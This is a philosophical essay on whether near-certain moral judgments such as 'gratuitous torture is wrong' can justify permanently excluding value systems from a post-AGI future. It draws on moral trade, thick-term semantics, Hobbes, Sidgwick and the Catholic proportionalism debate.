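# The triviality objection to excluding values by near-certain moral judgments

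## Barring values from the long-term future, and the objection stated

The triviality objection concerns whether anyone could justifiably exclude certain values from the long-term future. It targets a modest-sounding proposal to identify the few moral judgments that are beyond serious doubt, such as "gratuitous torture is wrong", and exclude any set of values that conflicts with them. The objection is that these judgments are beyond doubt only because of the words in them. "Gratuitous" already means something close to "unjustified", so nobody's values conflict with the judgment, and the proposal excludes nobody. The argument draws on several different debates and has no canonical statement by a single author.

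Recent writers have considered what might follow artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work that people can. Human arrangements have so far tended not to last. Dynasties fail, legislatures repeal laws, and children disagree with their parents. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) argues that AGI could end this by making it technically feasible to preserve a detailed statement of almost any values, and to build institutions that would very probably keep pursuing them for at least millions of years, plausibly trillions. Writers in this field also expect advanced technology to make it possible to settle other star systems and galaxies. The question is worth asking even if one doubts that prediction, since the argument requires only a large decision about values that nobody can later reverse.

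### Trading with people who want something else

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) considers how well such a future would go. It was published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value, and they do not expect everyone to agree on which futures those are. Superintelligent advisers could correct errors of fact and reasoning, but people who start from different intuitions and reflect in different ways could still disagree widely. Even two classical utilitarians, who both want as much happiness as possible, would have to agree on which experiences are best and which physical structures produce them most efficiently. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore put more hope in a minority, possibly as small as one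 person in a million, who arrive at the right view and then bargain with everyone else.

Toby Ord named this sort of bargain in *Moral Trade* (2015). A moral trade is an exchange after which each party thinks that the world is a better place, or that they have better met their own moral obligations. For example, if Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about litter, Bob might agree to start recycling if Annie stops littering.

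The same logic works on a larger scale. Suppose most people want a pleasant, recognisably human utopia, and a small group of total utilitarians wants the greatest possible sum of wellbeing. The majority could have the Milky Way and the utilitarians every other reachable galaxy. Each side would then get nearly the best future it can imagine, because the majority never cared much about distant galaxies. *Stratified utopia*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a similar division, in which resources near Earth go to mundane values and distant ones to exotic values. People can also exploit differences other than location, since some will want resources sooner than others, and some will accept risks (that aliens have already settled a galaxy, say) that others would give up resources to avoid.

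Dividing up resources is not always necessary, either. MacAskill and Moorhouse call two views "resource-compatible" when the same resources can almost fully satisfy both, even if the best use of them on one view is mostly worthless on the other. For example, one group might care only about bliss and another mainly about wisdom. Each group alone would build something the other finds nearly pointless, but together they might build a society whose members are both very blissful and very wise. If that society had 90% of the maximum value by each group's standards, two groups with equal resources would each get 90% instead of the 50% they would get by dividing the resources.

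There are also practical reasons for hope, because superintelligence could make iron-clad contracts possible and AI delegates would have abundant time to look for deals that people today never notice. Brian Tomasik had already argued more generally, in *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013), that agents with differing values may each expect to do better from compromise than from a winner-take-all fight.

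Some differences leave little to trade, though. Annie and Bob might both think worship supremely important but disagree about which god deserves it. No activity counts as worshipping both, so each has less to gain from trading with the other than with Claudia, who mostly cares about the environment. The problem is worst among people whose values are linear in resources, meaning that twice the resources would always be twice as good for them. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* illustrates this with a toy model of three groups. "Easygoers" lose interest once their own neighbourhood is in good order. "Bodhisattvas" want to fill the universe with diverse flourishing beings, and "rivals" want just as much of something incompatible, such as empty and untouched space. The easygoers leave the distant galaxies to the other two groups, and the future reaches B/(B + R) of its possible value,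 where B and R are the numbers of bodhisattvas and rivals, so half the value is lost if those numbers are equal.

Threats could do much more damage than that. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice does not. Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob hands over resources. If he gives in, the resources go to uses he does not value, and if he refuses, she may carry out the threat. Either way, he would probably prefer a world without Alice, whereas neither side of an ordinary trade would prefer a world without the other.

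A footnote to *Convergence and Compromise* supposes that executed threats consume 1% of all resources and the other 99% go to the best possible use. If bads and goods weigh equally, the future is worth 99 − 1 = 98% of the maximum. If bads weigh 100 times as much, it is worth 99 − 100 = −1%, which is worse than nothing. More generally, if threats consume a share *t* and bads weigh *w* times as much as goods, the total is (1 − *t*) − *wt*, which is negative when *w* exceeds (1 − *t*)/*t*.

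How alarming this is depends heavily on *w*, the extra weight on bads, which MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, tentatively puts at between four and ten. At ten, executed threats would have to consume about an eleventh of everything before the total reached zero. If they consumed 1%, they would lower the total by eleven points, which is a serious loss but far from a ruined future. Threats would destroy most of the value only if bads had a much heavier weight or many threats were executed. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that they have not looked deeply into threats, and that little public writing on them exists, partly because publicity could make threats more likely. They also doubt that law would solve the problem. Legal systems already punish extortion and blackmail, but none yet rules out every threat that destroys value.

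### Why bar anyone, and why only on near-certain grounds

Moral trade takes other people's values as given and looks for the best available deal. This seems like the wrong attitude toward some values. Alice threatens animals for profit, and one might hope to pay her to stop. A person who wants others to suffer for its own sake is harder to deal with, since he would spend his share on making them suffer. From here on, a *value system* means a body of views about what is good, right or owed that real people hold, or could hold and act on.

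Distance makes this worse. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) warns that a single star system under misguided or malevolent control could produce suffering many orders of magnitude worse than factory farming. If defence is easier than attack in space, neighbouring systems may be unable to stop it. The paper proposes that every colonising probe carry a superintelligent AI too strong for any colonist to overpower. The AI would enforce a short universal code: respect property rights, do not destroy the universe, and do not create astronomical suffering.

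The risk of destruction is a second reason to bar some values from the long-term future. In a version of the toy bodhisattva model that adds "destroyers", a single destroyer reduces the value of the whole future to zero. Forethought's wild guess is that between one person in ten thousand and one in a hundred million would be a destroyer. At one in a million, a group of a million powerholders would have about a 63% chance of including at least one. On the model's assumptions, adding powerholders helps until there are about ten thousand of them and does harm after that. This assumes that one actor could do so much damage alone, which Forethought considers rather unlikely because the others could demand verifiable commitments before letting anyone leave the solar system.

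Commenters raised a more everyday worry in the Alignment Forum discussion of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which people receive tradable claims on the reachable universe. One doubted that giving large fractions of it to religious fundamentalists and secular fanatics was a good idea. Another answered that the scenario has rules against slavery and torture. The first thought such rules were not well defined and nowhere near sufficient. The second cited the wars of religion, arguing that agreeing to live and let live had turned out better than most other deals anyone tried, and that the obvious alternative was an all-out war of ideas.

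Rules against torture, like the nightwatchman's code, restrict what people may do but leave everyone with a share of the resources and a vote on how the rules change. A more drastic option is an *exclusion criterion*, a test that denies a value system any share of the long-term future, or any say in it, if the system fails. The test applies to beliefs rather than behavior, so a man who thinks torture is wrong but tortures anyway would pass, and somebody else would have to stop him. The case for exclusion is that rogue actors might, as Forethought concedes, find a way around the letter of a code or get the code changed, and people with no resources and no say could do neither.

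Another, worse reason for barring people is that it leaves more resources for one's own values. In the toy model, removing the rivals raises the bodhisattvas' share from B/(B + R) to everything, and the rivals would gain in the same way by removing the bodhisattvas. Nearly everyone whose values are linear in resources would gain by excluding nearly everyone else who wants something incompatible. So it cannot be enough that a value system wastes resources by one's own lights, or the criterion would allow whoever is strongest to exclude anyone with incompatible values.

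The historical record is another reason to demand a very high standard of proof. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill observes that members of every generation have felt sure what a perfect society would look like, and that their descendants found the errors obvious. He expects any utopia designed today to fare no better. *Better Futures* has the same warning: MacAskill thinks people should act as though they have almost no idea what the best feasible futures look like. That warning is about committing to one vision. Barring a few value systems is a much smaller commitment, but it might still exclude the wrong people. If there are objective moral truths, MacAskill and Moorhouse think the correct view would probably strike most people as weird and even alien. Repugnance would then be a poor guide to which views to exclude. A rare value system might also contain an insight that everybody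 else is missing, and its holders may be the only people motivated to develop it.

Most mistakes of this kind can be undone later. Many rich countries ban psychedelic drugs, which the majority does not much value and a minority values highly. If that is an error, a later parliament can lift the ban. For this reason, Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends making new global governance arrangements explicitly temporary and putting off decisions about space. A permanent bar cannot be undone, so the case for it rests entirely on how confident people are when they impose it.

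Philosophers measure such confidence as a *credence*, a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). A credence of 0.95 would satisfy most people for most purposes, but here it means accepting a one-in-twenty chance of wrongly excluding someone permanently. With ten independent criteria at 0.95 each, the chance of at least one such mistake is about 40%. At 0.9999 each, it is about 0.1%. A *near-certain judgment* is a moral judgment that a person holds with credence so close to 1 that acting on it permanently seems safe. There is no agreed threshold. The objection starts from the natural thought that only near-certain judgments can justify a permanent bar. Some may think instead that a grave enough danger justifies a bar on weaker grounds, or that the better question is how to live with agents whose values differ from one's own, which Joe Carlsmith has written about.

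### The argument in four premises

One more definition is necessary. A judgment is *contentful*, as the word is used here, if at least one value system that real people hold denies it. A single existing sect is enough. A devil in a novel is not, because nobody needs to keep him out of the Andromeda galaxy. The argument then runs:

1. Only near-certain judgments may exclude a value system permanently.
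2. The near-certain moral judgments owe their certainty to words that already contain the verdict.
3. No actual value system denies a judgment of that kind.
4. A test that nobody fails excludes nobody.

Therefore, near-certain judgments cannot do the excluding.

Premises 2 to 4 are enough for this conclusion. Premise 1 makes it matter because it allows only near-certain judgments to exclude anyone. If those judgments cannot do so, no permanent exclusion on moral grounds is ever justified. Premises 2 and 3 together imply that no judgment is both near-certain and contentful, so a single judgment that was both would refute one of them. Either its certainty would come from something other than its wording, or some real value system would deny it despite its wording.

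The objection is only that being certain that gratuitous torture is wrong does not help to tell value systems apart. Someone can raise it without being sceptical about morality, and can be as sure as anyone that such torture is wrong.

A criterion that bars any value system denying that gratuitous torture is wrong would not bar the values of an official who tortures religious dissenters and sincerely believes that they deserve the pain. He agrees that gratuitous torture is wrong, and he once dismissed a guard for hurting prisoners for fun. But he sees his own torture of dissenters as deserved punishment, and so not gratuitous. The dissenter in his cellar also agrees that gratuitous torture is wrong, so the criterion allows both her values and his.

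Excluding him would take a judgment without the word "gratuitous", such as that torturing dissenters is wrong, or that nobody deserves such pain for what they believe. He denies both, so these judgments have content. But according to premise 2, the word "gratuitous" made the original judgment near-certain, and surveys on endless punishment show that other people also think terrible suffering can be deserved. If the objection is right, any judgment that would exclude him is not certain enough to justify barring him permanently.

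## How a word such as "gratuitous" carries the verdict

Premise 2 attributes the certainty of judgments such as "gratuitous torture is wrong" to words that already contain the verdict. Whether "gratuitous" contains one depends on which meaning is intended. The word comes from the Latin for something given freely, and it can still mean that, but most modern uses are critical. Merriam-Webster's *Gratuitous* lists "not called for by the circumstances" and "unwarranted". Oxford Learner's Dictionaries' *gratuitous* labels the word "disapproving" and defines it as "done without any good reason or purpose". Vocabulary.com's *gratuitous* gives the example of gratuitous violence in films, meaning violence that is excessive and offensive.

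These definitions run several ideas together, and most speakers never need to separate them. Replacing the word with each idea in turn gives four different sentences:

1. Torture without justification is wrong.
2. Torture for its own sake, or for pleasure, is wrong.
3. Torture that serves no purpose is wrong.
4. Torture beyond what its purpose needs is wrong.

Only sentence 1 is a tautology. To justify torture, in the sense that matters here, is to give a sufficient moral reason for it, and doing something terrible to a person without such a reason is what people mean by wronging him. Someone who said "this torture had no moral justification at all, but there was nothing wrong with it" would have misunderstood a word. The tautology doesn't help anyone decide which torture is wrong, even if, as some philosophers think, a truth about concepts can be informative.

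Sentence 2 is a claim about two slightly different motives, wanting suffering for its own sake and enjoying it. Hazlett, in *Non-Moral Evil*, collects examples of both from philosophers who define evil by its motives. Augustine stole pears with his friends and wrote that their only pleasure in it was that it was forbidden. Colin McGinn's evil person takes pleasure in other people's pain. Saying that there is nothing wrong with torturing for pleasure would be repugnant, but not contradictory. An aristocrat who thought that the strong may amuse themselves with the weak could say this and use every word correctly.

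Sentence 3 looks similar but covers different cases. Pleasure is a purpose, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Torture* includes sadistic pleasure among the possible purposes of torture, alongside confession, information, punishment and coercion. Read strictly, sentence 3 does not apply to a guard who tortures prisoners for fun, and it applies to hardly anyone else, since people who torture usually want something. Specifying a *good* purpose would rule out fun, but it would also bring the verdict back in, because "torture that serves no good purpose is wrong" is close to sentence 1. The Oxford definition has the same ambiguity, because it uses the phrase "good reason or purpose" without specifying what makes one good.

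"Serves no purpose" can also refer either to what the torturer wants or to what he achieves. Gregory Fried, reviewing Uwe Steinhoff's *On the Ethics of Torture* (2013), describes a German case in which police threatened a kidnapper with torture until he revealed where he had hidden a child. The police did not know that the child was already dead. If they had carried out the threat, they would have been torturing him to save the child, but the torture would have saved nobody.

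Sentence 4 is about the quantity of pain. An interrogator who learns where the bomb is after ten minutes and carries on for another hour has inflicted an hour of gratuitous pain in this sense. The sentence doesn't restrict the purpose, so a careful torturer with a monstrous purpose could accept and comply with it. If he wants to give heretics the pain he thinks they deserve, he only has to stop once he has inflicted that amount.

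Anyone who uses "gratuitous torture is wrong" to exclude values risks switching between two meanings of "gratuitous". The judgment seems impossible to doubt when the word means "unjustified", and it seems to exclude sadists when the word means "for pleasure". These are separate judgments, and certainty about one does not justify certainty about the other. So premise 2 is correct about the example if "gratuitous" means "unjustified".

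It does not follow that the other sentences are doubtful. A 2013 post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, *some objective moral truths*, lists "Torturing human babies simply for personal enjoyment is wrong". This is sentence 2 with a particular victim, and most readers will be as sure of it as they are of anything in ethics. It does not contain the word "gratuitous", and "for personal enjoyment" describes a motive without condemning it, so if any word makes the judgment certain, it must be "torturing".

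### Thick terms and moralised terms

Many words both evaluate and describe. Philosophers call them *thick terms*, a label that comes from Bernard Williams's work in the 1980s. Standard examples are "cruel", "rude", "generous" and "courageous". "Good" and "wrong" are *thin* because they evaluate without describing much. Williams thought that a thick concept is guided by the world, since the facts determine whether it applies, and that it also guides action, since it often gives people a reason to act.

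A *moralised term* goes further, because its definition includes wrongness or lack of justification. Examples are "unjustified" and, when it means the same thing, "gratuitous". A thick term usually carries a weaker evaluation. Calling a remark cruel normally implies that it was bad in some way, but a man's friend might think a cruel remark was still the right thing to say because nothing gentler would have stopped him from drinking himself to death. So people can and do deny that cruelty is always wrong, even if nobody can sensibly deny that it is bad in some way.

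Whether anyone can sensibly deny even the weaker claim depends on how the word comes to express an evaluation. In 1958 Philippa Foot argued that some evaluations follow from plain descriptions. She thought that someone who accepts that a remark causes offence by indicating a lack of respect cannot consistently deny that it is rude, and that to call it rude is to condemn it. This would greatly help anyone looking for an exclusion criterion, because a person who accepted the facts but refused to condemn would be making a mistake about language.

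R. M. Hare replied, using slurs as examples, that the same pattern of inference gives absurd results with other words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* adapts his reply to the word "lewd". Suppose that an overt sexual display is lewd by definition, and that anything lewd is bad in some way. Then anyone who admits that a dance is an overt sexual display must think it bad in some way. But many people admit the first and deny the second without contradicting themselves. Foot's partial answer is that refusing to call a dried plum a prune does not stop it from being one. Similarly, the dance may be lewd whether or not its admirers like the word. Even so, the admirers can accept every fact about the dance and see nothing bad in it, so the condemnation must come from something other than the facts.

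According to Pekka Väyrynen, in *Thick Concepts and Underdetermination*, the standard view is that the meaning of a thick term such as "cruel" includes an evaluation as well as a description. That would explain why it sounds contradictory to say that mocking an insecure person for fun is cruel but not bad in any way. Väyrynen himself thinks the evaluation arises from conversation. People who call something cruel nearly always disapprove of it, and because everyone knows this, listeners take the disapproval for granted.

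Väyrynen denies that the evaluation is an implicature, the technical name for an ordinary hint, because it is harder to take back. Someone who answers a party invitation with "I have to work" hints that she will not come, but she can add that she is coming anyway. It sounds much worse to call a man selfish for taking the last piece of cake and then add that you do not mean it was bad in any way. Speakers can still set the evaluation aside less directly. Somebody might complain that this year's carnival was fun but not lewd, and hope for a lewder one next year. If badness were part of the meaning of "lewd", the speaker would be hoping for a carnival that was worse in some way, which does not seem to be what the speaker wants.

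The dispute makes little difference to the triviality objection. On the standard view, "cruelty is bad in some way" is an analytic truth, meaning that it is true because of what its words mean, and premise 2 describes it correctly. On Väyrynen's view, it is a substantive claim that almost everyone who uses the word happens to accept, so its certainty comes from widespread agreement and premise 2 is mistaken about it. On both views, the claim would exclude very few people, because those who reject the evaluation tend to avoid the word. Väyrynen gives the example of Oscar Wilde, who was willing to call a short story "disgusting" and "horrible" at the libel trial of 1895. When asked whether it was blasphemous, he replied that "blasphemous" was not a word of his.

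When enough people reject the evaluation, they do start to deny the sentence openly. "Blasphemy is wrong" has millions of deniers, so it is contentful. But few people who know this would be confident enough in the sentence to bar all its deniers from the future. Thick terms therefore seem to produce the pattern that the objection predicts. The sentence is safe to assert while everyone shares the attitude that goes with the word, but it begins to exclude people once they stop sharing it. This is only a tendency, and one good counterexample would refute premises 2 and 3 together.

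### Whether "torture" is itself moralised

If "torture" meant something like "wrongful infliction of extreme pain", every sentence condemning torture would be trivial, including the one about babies. Some English words do work this way. In setting out Steinhoff's argument, Fried observes that people do not call justifiable violence "assault" or justifiable killing "murder", because they can call both "self-defense". They have no separate word for the justifiable infliction of pain, and call all of it torture.

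Steinhoff has a reason to notice this, since he argues that torture can be justified in rare cases of self-defence. The missing word puts him at a disadvantage, because he has to say that he is defending torture, while someone who defends killing in self-defence does not have to call it murder. But readers who may find his thesis appalling still understand it, and they do not think that he has misused the word. This is good evidence that "torture" is not a moralised term.

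Steinhoff's definition of torture also leaves the moral question open. He defines it as "the knowing infliction of continuous or repeated extreme physical suffering" for non-medical purposes, where "extreme" means roughly as bad as drilling into the unprotected nerve of a tooth. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's definition, the torturer intentionally inflicts extreme physical suffering on a defenceless person who has not consented, substantially curtailing that person's autonomy, generally to break the victim's will. This definition doesn't mention wrongness either. The entry then argues that torture is inherently wrong because it hurts so badly and overrides autonomy, and asks whether an emergency could still justify it. Neither step would make sense if the definition had already settled the moral question.

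The same entry excludes two plainly justified acts from torture, which might suggest that justification is still part of the concept. In one, a woman sinks her teeth into a rapist's face, causing him excruciating pain until he stops. In the other, a climber cuts off a companion's trapped arm to save his life. The entry gives other reasons for excluding them. The woman is defending herself, and her act lacks torture's relationship to autonomy, while the amputation is consensual and aims at the companion's welfare. A variation on the first case supports this explanation. A mugger who bites a man's hand until he lets go of his bag has no justification, yet "torture" seems like the wrong word for that too.

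The word "torture" is not neutral, though. When people dispute whether waterboarding is torture, both sides may know exactly what the interrogators do to the prisoner. They care about the word because it condemns the act, and because the United Nations Convention against Torture accepts no exceptional circumstances as a justification for torture. "Torture" is therefore probably a thick term. Perhaps nobody can call something torture without implying that it is bad in some way, but this is a much weaker claim than that it is wrong on balance.

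The sentence about babies can be rewritten without "gratuitous" as "It is wrong to inflict extreme pain on a baby simply because one enjoys it." Hardly anyone will be less confident of this version, and none of its words contains the verdict. Premise 2 is therefore false as a claim about every near-certain moral judgment, even though it is true of "gratuitous torture is wrong" on the most natural reading. The objector can still rely on premise 3, conceding that the certainty comes from somewhere else but insisting that no actual value system denies the sentence.

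### Agreeing on a sentence and disagreeing on what it covers

Premise 3 also faces a good reply. *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms* (Plunkett and Sundell 2013) begins with a story of Hare's about a missionary who lands on an island of cannibals. The missionary and the cannibals both use "good" as a general term of praise, but they apply it to different sorts of people and actions. If the missionary preached that everyone should try to be good, the cannibals might all agree with him and then carry on as before.

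Someone can agree with a sentence and disagree about what it covers. Suppose a cook accepts that nobody should serve poisonous mushrooms, but recommends death caps because he believes they are harmless. His recipe calls for poisonous mushrooms, though he would deny it. The official who tortures religious dissenters because he believes they deserve the pain may be in the same position. If they do not deserve it, and nothing else justifies it, then his torture is gratuitous and his doctrine endorses gratuitous torture. On this reply, the exclusion criterion should apply to what a value system actually endorses, and the official fails it even though he accepts the sentence "gratuitous torture is wrong".

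Philosophers disagree about how to describe such cases. On the traditional view, two people have a genuine moral disagreement only if they mean the same thing by the key words. Plunkett and Sundell think that people can disagree while meaning different things, because they may be arguing about how to use a word. Schroeter, Schroeter and Toh oppose such accounts in *The Limits of Metalinguistic Negotiation*, stressing the role of shared meanings. If the official and his prisoner mean the same thing by "gratuitous", they disagree about whether it applies to what happens in the cellar. If they mean different things, they never agreed on a single claim. The reply works in both cases because it relies only on the fact that accepting a form of words does not settle what a person's values permit.

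A person applying the criterion has to make the disputed judgment before she can use the agreed sentence. Nobody can show that the official's torture is unjustified without deciding whether dissenters deserve pain for their beliefs, which is exactly what he and his prisoner disagree about. The word "poisonous" is different, because a chemist can show that death caps are poisonous without first deciding what the cook should serve.

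Suppose she has a credence of 1 in "unjustified torture is wrong", because it is a tautology, and a credence of 0.97 in "torturing dissenters is unjustified". To exclude the official for endorsing unjustified torture, she needs both claims to be true, and her credence that they both are is 0.97. If she bars him permanently on this ground, she accepts a 3% chance of being wrong, which her certainty about the tautology does not reduce.

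This helps the official's defender less than he might like, because 0.97 is only an illustration and she may be entitled to 0.9999. But then she could exclude the official directly, for thinking that dissenters deserve torture, and she would not need the sentence about gratuitous torture.

The reply is stronger when "gratuitous" has one of its factual meanings. An inquisitor might torture people only to get accurate information. Some opponents of torture argue that it does not work, because victims tell their torturers whatever they want to hear. If that is true of his methods, his torture achieves nothing, and one could show this from his own records without any moral premise he rejects. His doctrine would then endorse gratuitous torture, in the sense of torture that fails to serve its purpose. But his mistake would be factual, the kind MacAskill and Moorhouse expect superintelligent advisers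 to correct. It would be strange to bar his values from the future permanently when showing him the records might be enough to stop him.

### A substitution test

The method used on "gratuitous" works on other moral sentences too. Given a judgment that seems beyond doubt:

1. Find the words that might already contain a verdict. Adjectives are the likeliest place, especially ones like "needless", "excessive", "innocent" and "undeserved".
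2. Replace each one with a description that somebody who approves of the act could accept as accurate. If the word has several meanings, write a separate sentence for each.
3. Repeat this until no word is left that the two sides of the dispute would apply differently because of their moral views.
4. Ask whether a person could deny the result without misusing a word, and how confident one is in the result on its own.

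"Rudeness is bad" is an example. If we replace "rudeness" with Foot's description, the sentence becomes "causing offence by indicating a lack of respect is bad". A political satirist may well deny that, since his job involves indicating a lack of respect for ministers. The new sentence makes a substantive claim, and most people will be less sure of it than of the original.

Step 3 matters for a sentence like "torturing the innocent is wrong". Jeff McMahan's *Torture in Principle and in Practice* (2008) defines an innocent person, when the question is whom it is permissible to kill, as someone who bears no moral responsibility for a wrong that killing him might prevent or correct. Adapting this to torture gives "it is wrong to torture someone who bears no moral responsibility for a wrong that torturing him might prevent or correct". That is not a tautology, because the moral words in it concern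 the victim's responsibility and leave open what one may do to him. But the official could accept it, since he thinks that dissenters are responsible for a serious wrong. Substituting a description of what the victim has done gives "it is wrong to torture someone for leaving the official religion", which the official denies.

The cancellability test from philosophy of language is a useful check on step 4. As the Brains Blog's *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium* describes it, the test is to explicitly cancel the piece of information in question and see whether the result sounds contradictory. "The torture was unjustified, but I don't mean that it was wrong" sounds contradictory, whereas "He tortured them for fun, but I don't mean that it was wrong" sounds monstrous but not contradictory. The test is fallible. People also find it odd to call an act cruel and then cancel the badness,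 but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this doesn't show that badness is part of the word's meaning, because Väyrynen's view also predicts it.

The substitutions can also go wrong. Nobody has a neutral description that fits all and only the things people call cruel, and John McDowell argued that an outsider who did not understand the point of such a word could never learn to apply it as insiders do. A replacement may therefore cover acts that the original word did not, and a person's confidence may fall for that reason alone. Tone can also affect judgments. The Crooked Timber post discusses a study of the trolley problem, in which one can turn a runaway trolley away from five people and onto a track with one. Subjects tended to support flipping the switch when it was described as saving the five, but not when it was described as killing the one. If confidence in a moral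 sentence falls after a substitution, trying a second replacement with a different tone can help show whether the original word was responsible for the confidence. If confidence survives even a cold and clumsy paraphrase, as it does for the sentence about babies, it probably did not depend on the word.

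## The same complaint about murder, theft and unnecessary suffering

Like "gratuitous", the words "murder", "theft" and "arbitrary" can contain a verdict. Philosophers have noticed such words since antiquity, and theologians and lawyers have had to deal with them too. Because theologians and lawyers needed rules that would settle real cases, their disputes show what happens when somebody tries to replace the verdict with a description.

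### Names that already imply badness

Aristotle, in *The Nicomachean Ethics*, places each virtue between two vices. A brave person fears the right things to the right degree, while a coward fears too much and a rash person too little. But he says some feelings and actions, including spite, envy, adultery, theft and murder, have no right amount because they "have names that already imply badness". Nobody can commit adultery well by choosing the right woman and the right time. He thinks looking for a right amount of these things is as absurd as looking for a right amount of cowardice, which already means fearing too much.

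The comparison with cowardice suggests that this is a point about words. If "murder" means killing that one ought not to do, then nobody ought ever to murder, but knowing this doesn't help a juror decide whether a particular killing was murder. Aristotle also thinks that the acts themselves are bad, which is a further claim in the case of adultery. Adultery can be described without a verdict, as sex with someone other than one's spouse, and couples in open marriages deny that it is always wrong. So "adultery is wrong" would exclude some people's values, while "murder is wrong" may exclude nobody's, although Aristotle lists them together.

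Thomas Hobbes argued in *De Cive*, which appeared in English in 1651, that natural law, the rules reason discovers for keeping the peace, forbids theft, murder and adultery but doesn't settle which acts those words cover. He left that to civil law, by which he meant the commands of whoever holds supreme power. Taking a thing is theft only if it belongs to somebody else, and the ruler's laws determine what belongs to whom. Killing is murder only if those laws forbid it, and a union that counts as marriage in one city may count as adultery in another.

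Hobbes's best example is Sparta, where young men who took certain goods without being caught went unpunished. Most people would say Sparta permitted theft. Hobbes thinks it had merely made a law that goods taken this way belonged to the taker. On his account, no state can permit theft, because any taking it permits is not theft. A criterion that excluded every value system that favours theft would therefore admit Sparta, and also a state in which the strong took everything from the weak, as long as the strong had first passed a law allowing it.

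Hobbes thinks that a ruler who kills his subjects for reasons that right reason would reject still sins against natural law, although no subject may punish him for it. So Hobbes has a standard outside the civil law, which is whether an action tends toward peace. But that standard is much more controversial than "murder is wrong", since a revolutionary may well think that some things matter more than peace.

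Hobbes wanted a ruler to settle how these words apply because he thought that private people could not. He observes that when people dislike somebody else's good action, they call it by the name of a similar vice, and that they call bad actions virtuous when they like them. Two soldiers can agree that rashness is bad and still disagree about whether last night's raid was rash or brave.

Two centuries later, Henry Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics*, used the term "sham-axioms" for principles that seem self-evident only because they affirm that it is right to do what it is right to do. One of his examples is the principle of justice that we ought to give every man his own. A judge dividing an estate can't apply this principle until she knows what each claimant's own is. If it is whatever he already holds, thieves may keep what they stole. If it is whatever the law assigns him, the principle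 once required people to return fugitive slaves to their owners. Sidgwick thinks the only definition left is "that which it is right he should have", which reduces the principle to the claim that it is right to give people what it is right for them to have.

Hobbes had started from the same definition of justice, but it led him to ask why anybody calls anything his own. He concluded that ownership comes from agreement, since nature gave everything to people in common. This makes the principle more than trivial, because "give people what the agreed laws assign them" is a substantive rule, but any abolitionist who hid a fugitive slave would have denied it.

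Sidgwick found the same emptiness in much of Greek ethics. He thought its general statements about virtue were defensible only as definitions of the problem, not as attempts to solve it. Aristotle's claim that good conduct lies between two kinds of bad conduct "indicates the whereabouts of Virtue" without giving a method for finding it. The tautological reading of "gratuitous torture is wrong" has the same defect.

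He also explained why intelligent people fall for sham-axioms. They want to escape doubtful and disputed moral opinions, so they take refuge in principles that are "incontrovertible but tautological and insignificant". Somebody designing an exclusion criterion could easily make the same mistake. If she throws away every moral sentence that anybody disputes, she will keep all the tautologies, because nobody disputes those.

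It doesn't follow that she will keep nothing else. Sidgwick himself went on to propose axioms that he considered both self-evident and informative. His complaint therefore supports a weaker claim than premise 2. It gives a reason to suspect any moral sentence that everybody accepts, but not to think that every such sentence is certain because of its wording.

### Formal and material norms

Catholic theologians had a long argument about this in the late twentieth century. The Church taught that some kinds of act are wrong whatever the circumstances. Several theologians came to doubt this, among them Joseph Fuchs, in "The Absoluteness of Moral Terms" (1971), and Louis Janssens, in "Ontic Evil and Moral Evil". Curran and McCormick included both essays in a collection on moral norms. "Ontic evil" is Janssens's name for harm, such as pain or death, considered before any moral judgment about it.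 On this view, causing harm is morally wrong only if one lacks a proportionate reason. Critics called the view proportionalism.

Proportionalists could accept that murder is always wrong. Germain Grisez, who opposed them, writes in *Christian Moral Principles* that people who deny specific moral absolutes often divide norms into two kinds. A *material norm*, such as "killing is wrong", describes behaviour, and they think it has exceptions. A *formal norm*, such as "murder is wrong" where "murder" means wrongful killing, describes the act in moral language. Formal norms have no exceptions, but Grisez calls them truisms.

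Suppose a gunman offers to release twenty hostages if a visitor kills one of them. Both sides of the dispute accept the formal norm "do not murder", but it doesn't settle what the visitor should do. A proportionalist might think that saving twenty lives is a proportionate reason to shoot the hostage, so the shooting would not be murder. The material norm "never intentionally kill an innocent person" requires the visitor to refuse.

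The two sides even disagreed about which kind of norm Thomas Aquinas had in mind. *The Teaching of Theologians from St. Thomas Aquinas until Vatican Council II* reports that Janssens and several others believed Aquinas recognised only formal absolutes, such as never killing anyone unjustly. Other scholars of Aquinas, including Servais Pinckaers and Patrick Lee, vigorously rejected this.

In *Moral Absolutes* (1991), the legal philosopher John Finnis argued against the new theology. According to Catholic Bridge's *About John Finnis*, he defended norms about kinds of action that one can specify without relying on other moral premises. Finnis gives examples in *Veritatis Splendor* (2015), an essay on the encyclical in which Pope John Paul II condemned proportionalism. The relevant precepts exclude acts such as doing something in order to bring about an innocent person's death, or having sex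 when at least one partner is married to someone else. They are not worded as bans on killing unjustly or having unchaste sex.

Finnis adds that what matters is how the person considering the act would describe it in his own deliberation. The visitor can admit that he is thinking of killing a hostage to free the others and still not concede that it would be wrong. Finnis's norms therefore come close to passing the substitution test, which replaces a verdict with a description that both sides can accept. An essay in Public Discourse makes the same kind of replacement for "murder", defining it as the intentional killing of an innocent human being precisely so that "murder is wrong" will not be a tautology. It then argues that murder is always wrong because it deliberately damages the basic good of human life. "Innocent" might still need further description in some disputes, but everyone can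 agree that the hostage has not attacked or threatened anybody.

Finnis seems right that one can state an exceptionless norm without moral language, but premise 2 allows for that. The objector claims that such norms are not near-certain, and the history of this dispute supports him. Finnis reports that the encyclical says theories on which no act is intrinsically evil are found even in seminaries and faculties of theology. People who shared a scripture, a tradition and a pope still could not agree about material norms. Outside the Church, most utilitarians would tell the visitor to shoot if they were confident that the gunman would keep his word.

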